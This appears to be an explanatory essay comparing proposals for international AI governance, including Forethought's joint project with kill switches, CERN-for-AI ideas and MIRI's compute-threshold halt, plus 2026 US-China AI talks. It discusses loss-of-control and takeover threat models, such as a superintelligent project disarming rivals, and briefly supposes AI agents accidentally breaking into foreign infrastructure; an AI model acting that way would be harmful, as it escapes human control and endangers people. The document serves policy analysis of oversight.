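Forethought adds physical checks. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch. Each founder would also hold one part of the encrypted model weights. Forethought admits that the US government might not accept the kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own.

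The main safety benefit of an international project would be the same as that of a purely American one. It could slow down during the takeoff for as long as it kept its lead over China. Forethought thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

The United States would get money, talent and a secure supply of chips in return for sharing control of the project. Its allies could also pressure it, for example by refusing to sell it the machines that print advanced chips. Forethought expects such threats to become more plausible if leaders come to believe in an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress once AI improves AI. It thinks leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which would reduce the chance of such a project.

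### Limiting AI research and calling a convention

Under the draft treaty, members would need the project's approval to train their own models with more than $10^{27}$ operations, the individual calculations chips perform during training. Inspectors would have to verify that the new model couldn't do much to automate AI research.

Forethought's series suggests that an international project could restrict only the most dangerous AI abilities, above all AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting and reasoning about ethics. Companies would keep more of their business, and governments would have better advice during the takeoff. Forethought isn't sure that this is technically feasible. One difficulty is that programming is both one of the most useful things AI does for customers and a large part of AI research.

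Under another proposal in the series, the United States would stop frontier development for one month once AI crossed an agreed capability threshold, and invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems that an intelligence explosion would cause. A month would allow little safety research. In Gan's model, a one-month pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the risk only from 75% to about 72%. Most of the value would therefore have to come from the treaties, and a month is very little time to write them, let alone arrange inspections. Forethought concedes that it is unclear whether enforcement would work.

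### Could the first builder become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that the project that builds the first AGI could give its governing board the power of a world government, even though nobody had voted to create one. Somebody has to choose which instructions the AGI will follow, and the board is the obvious candidate. If alignment works, the board then controls the AGI and the systems it builds. If those systems quickly become superintelligent, the project may be able to disarm every army, stop every rival and run most of the economy.

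A private company is the least likely to become a world government, since its own government can watch it and take it over. A coalition is harder to stop than a single country because it starts with more military power, may include the whole chip supply chain, and has fewer enemies outside it. So an international project could make a world government more likely while reducing the chance that one person controls it.

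Forethought's draft treaty would make the arrangement temporary, requiring a new settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Voting shares would be fixed because, after AGI, a country might create many digital citizens and claim more votes. Countries outside the project would receive part of the profits, access to some models and a promise to respect their sovereignty, if they did not train large models without permission or attack any member.

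More controversially, Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project that represents everyone. It argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, whereas including the rest of humanity multiplies it by only about ten. It also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Those left out may not be persuaded. China in particular would have to believe that the coalition will keep its promise of sovereignty even after it becomes strong enough to break it.

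Forethought's support for the whole plan is tentative. The project's designer has become more hesitant since writing it, partly because an intelligence explosion now looks more likely to be muted, and partly because ordinary commercial incentives might lead companies to solve alignment. If both are true, well-regulated companies could be safe enough, and a monopoly would add a risk of power concentration for little benefit.

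### What a "CERN for AI" might be

CERN is the European laboratory where many countries do particle physics together. Politicians and researchers often call for a CERN for AI, but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of what it would do. RAND sorts the overlapping proposals into five concepts and suggests comparing their value with Porter's five forces, which businesses use to judge a market by the strength of existing rivals, the threat of new ones, the available substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers.

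*A CERN for AI is a distraction* informally lists widely differing proposals, including an institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power, and a joint project that builds frontier models. These would score very differently on Porter's questions. A new frontier lab would face rich competitors and depend on the same chip suppliers as they do. A safety institute would have fewer rivals, because companies put less money into safety. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* cites a RAND analysis to argue, similarly, that a European CERN for AI could soon overtake industry leaders who invest far more in capability than in safety.

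A safety institute would help mainly by making each month of research more productive. It couldn't give a hurried lab more time or make it stop. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes a similar objection and favors an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. It also predicts that the version of a CERN for AI most popular with politicians would become one more lab, two or three generations behind the leaders unless everyone else pauses.

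*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) openly proposes a new developer of frontier models, a partnership of "AI bridge powers" that would protect its members' sovereignty, security and economies at a time when the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power. In Gan's model, adding a fourth equal lab to three raises the risk from 75% to 81%. A partnership that stayed well behind the leading labs would add less pressure, but would do less for its members' independence.

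The extra builder might still lead to fewer builders later. Forethought lists the threat of an "Airbus for AGI" among the ways allies could persuade the United States to share control. (European countries created Airbus partly to avoid an American monopoly on airliners.) If the threat worked, the allies' partnership could merge into a joint project with the United States, but otherwise the world would have one more competitor.

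### MIRI's proposal for a halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose stopping frontier AI development altogether. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would eventually include every country, and the halt could last for decades.

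| Training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |

Existing models would stay in use, but the ban would stop anyone from training most of them again. For example, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is over the limit. The ban starts at a thousandth of the amount of training for which Forethought's project would require permission. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

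Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A small company could own a 16-chip cluster without monitoring, and would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold with it and about two years to reach the prohibited one, if each chip performs $10^{15}$ useful operations a second.

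The agreement also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes $10^{27}$ operations now would take $10^{24}$ in a little over six years. A sudden breakthrough could reduce the computation faster, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of progress by itself. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but think the alternative would eventually be to monitor home computers, which they consider wrong even if it were possible.

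To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and give inspectors physical access to the facilities that house them. They would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, which makes the ban less difficult to enforce than it may seem. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of illegal research.

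Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one still pursued superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means. Outsiders could limit how long a pause lasts. Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

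### What the halt would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that people would lose the benefits of more capable AI, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that the United States would give up its lead. They also admit that inspectors might leak secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers to track researchers and control computing. But they think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because the first aligned superintelligence might answer to only one to ten people.

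The halt also shares the "dry tinder" problem of *AI 2040*'s Plan A, because existing chips stay in use and would be available to a country that broke the agreement. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would delay such a country by perhaps a decade or more, but far fewer governments would agree to that. If leaders suspected a secret project, they would have to choose between trusting the agreement and racing to finish first.

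Scher and colleagues don't think a shorter pause would be enough. They accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk compared with a race, but nobody knows how long alignment will take. They also reject the hope, central to Greenblatt's plans, that early AGI could do the remaining alignment work, because a system capable enough to do it may already be dangerous.

The proposal also calls for acting before the danger is clearer, because once a system can automate much of AI research, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train. The draft mostly controls training, and this part of it may already be out of date. The research agents in Anthropic's alignment experiment ran on an existing model, and their training runs were probably far too short to need approval. Such agents could remain in service under the proposed halt, and somebody could use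 them for the forbidden research. The proposal claims only that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025.

Restrictions would end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods worked. Another possible condition is a development project that the whole world monitors. A halt and a joint project could therefore be two stages of the same plan, with the project using the time gained by the halt.

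### Why MIRI rejects racing and a national project

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written by two members of the same team in May 2025, compares four scenarios. In the first, countries build an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal ability to halt AI development on demand, and eventually use it. In the second, a US national project races for global dominance. The third, "light touch", leaves AI to private companies, much as now. In the fourth, countries keep one another's progress slow by threatening sabotage.

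| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent dictatorship. A national project scores worse on this risk than private companies do. Davidson and Hadshar agree, although MIRI is far more worried about misalignment. The national project's one advantage over light touch is that centralised safeguards would keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

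The team lists seven things that a national project would have to do: stay ahead, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits on hardware or software, avoid misalignment, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and avoid a power grab. If the project had an independent 90% chance of managing each (an invented figure), it would have a 48% chance of managing all seven. Some failures would be survivable. For example, a project that merely lost its lead wouldn't necessarily destroy anyone.

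The halt's low risk ratings seem to apply only if it works. Governments would have to agree to it, detect violations, deal with those outside the agreement and maintain the halt until somebody solved alignment, and the chances of success at these steps also multiply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* acknowledges that a halt is difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy. Building the off switch is easier to justify, because even governments that doubt the danger of misalignment might need it to respond to terrorism or an AI accident.

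### The designs compared

The table adds *AI 2040*'s Plan A, the verified slowdown in which companies continue under common limits.

| Design | Builders | Time gained | Who can stop development | Outsiders | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's joint project | One, plus any it permits | Months at a time, while its lead lasts | The US, and every founder if it gets a kill switch | Receive benefits if they don't compete | High, with some checks on the US |
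| CERN for AI that only does safety research | No change | None, though research may go faster | Nobody new | Carry on as before | Little change |
| Bridge-power frontier project | One more | None, and it may intensify the race | Members, for their own project only | US and Chinese labs carry on | Lower |
| *AI 2040*'s Plan A | Dozens of companies | Years | Each government, under shared limits | Most join, and inspectors look for secret projects | Moderate, because two governments set the limits |
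| MIRI's halt | None at the frontier | Possibly decades | Development has already stopped | Export controls, sanctions, possibly sabotage | Nobody has superintelligence, but states gain powers of surveillance |

Plan A and the halt gain the most time, and both need China's agreement at the start. Forethought's project doesn't need that agreement, so it may be easier to begin, but it gains much less time. Neither Lifland's 28% nor Greenblatt's 7% is an estimate for a project like Forethought's.

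### When is it worth trying?

A failed attempt at a deal could leave the world worse off. Governments might hoard chips before the limits begin, or conclude from the other side's proposals that AGI is worth pursuing in secret. A country that slowed down to show good faith would lose part of its lead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 43% if nobody tries, 28% if an attempt succeeds and 48% if it fails. With a probability of success $p$, trying reduces the risk if

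$$28p + 48(1-p) < 43, \qquad p > \frac{48-43}{48-28} = 25\%$$

At an even chance of success, trying brings the risk down to 38%. At a 10% chance, it raises the risk to 46%.

| Risk if nobody tries | Risk after success | Risk after failure | Trying pays if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 28% | 48% | 25% |
| 43% | 28% | 44% | 6% |
| 43% | 28% | 58% | 50% |
| 43% | 38% | 48% | 50% |

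The harm from failure matters as much as the chance of success. *AI 2040* gives its Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening, which is below the 25% threshold. But that range includes futures in which no president seriously tries, so the chance given a real attempt should be higher. Even at 15%, trying would lower the expected risk as long as failure added less than about 2.6 percentage points. Failed talks could also reduce the risk if they produced something useful, such as better inspection methods or domestic safety rules, and then trying would lower the expected risk at any chance of success.

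Governments can also limit the harm by going in stages, as Scher and colleagues recommend. They would start with transparency and measures to build confidence, then add restrictions as political will grew. Suppose that a full attempt has a 20% chance of success. Made all at once, it would raise the risk from 43% to 44%. Now suppose that preliminary talks have a 40% chance of going well, in which case the full attempt has an even chance. If they go badly, the governments stop there, and the talks have added only half a point to the risk. The overall risk is then

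$$0.6 \times 43.5 + 0.4 \times (0.5 \times 28 + 0.5 \times 48) = 41.3\%$$

The chance of a deal is still 20%, but the attempt is now worthwhile because, if it is going to fail, the governments usually find out before they have risked much.

### Where US–China talks stand

The United States and China have started preliminary talks, though neither has proposed a slowdown. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the next exchange would take place by November. The governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the Americans call the talks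 the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese call them the AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the name doesn't mean the talks are about AI that surpasses humans.

The AI incident channel that the US and China are planning could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need to assure Beijing that it wasn't an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Those reporting rules might be the most useful part for a later agreement on limits, because a government can't show a rival that its labs are obeying the limits if it doesn't know what they are doing.

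Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China, in its account of the meeting, promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

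The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed AI should never carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement also wouldn't slow the development of more capable systems.

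Trump's position is unclear. He said after the meeting that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out both Plan A and a halt. In The Straits Times' preview of the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

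On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply chain, though he thinks it is probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The restrictions may preserve the American lead, but a separate Chinese supply chain would make a later agreement harder to verify, because inspectors could no longer trace most advanced chips from a few factories in countries allied to the United States. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026).
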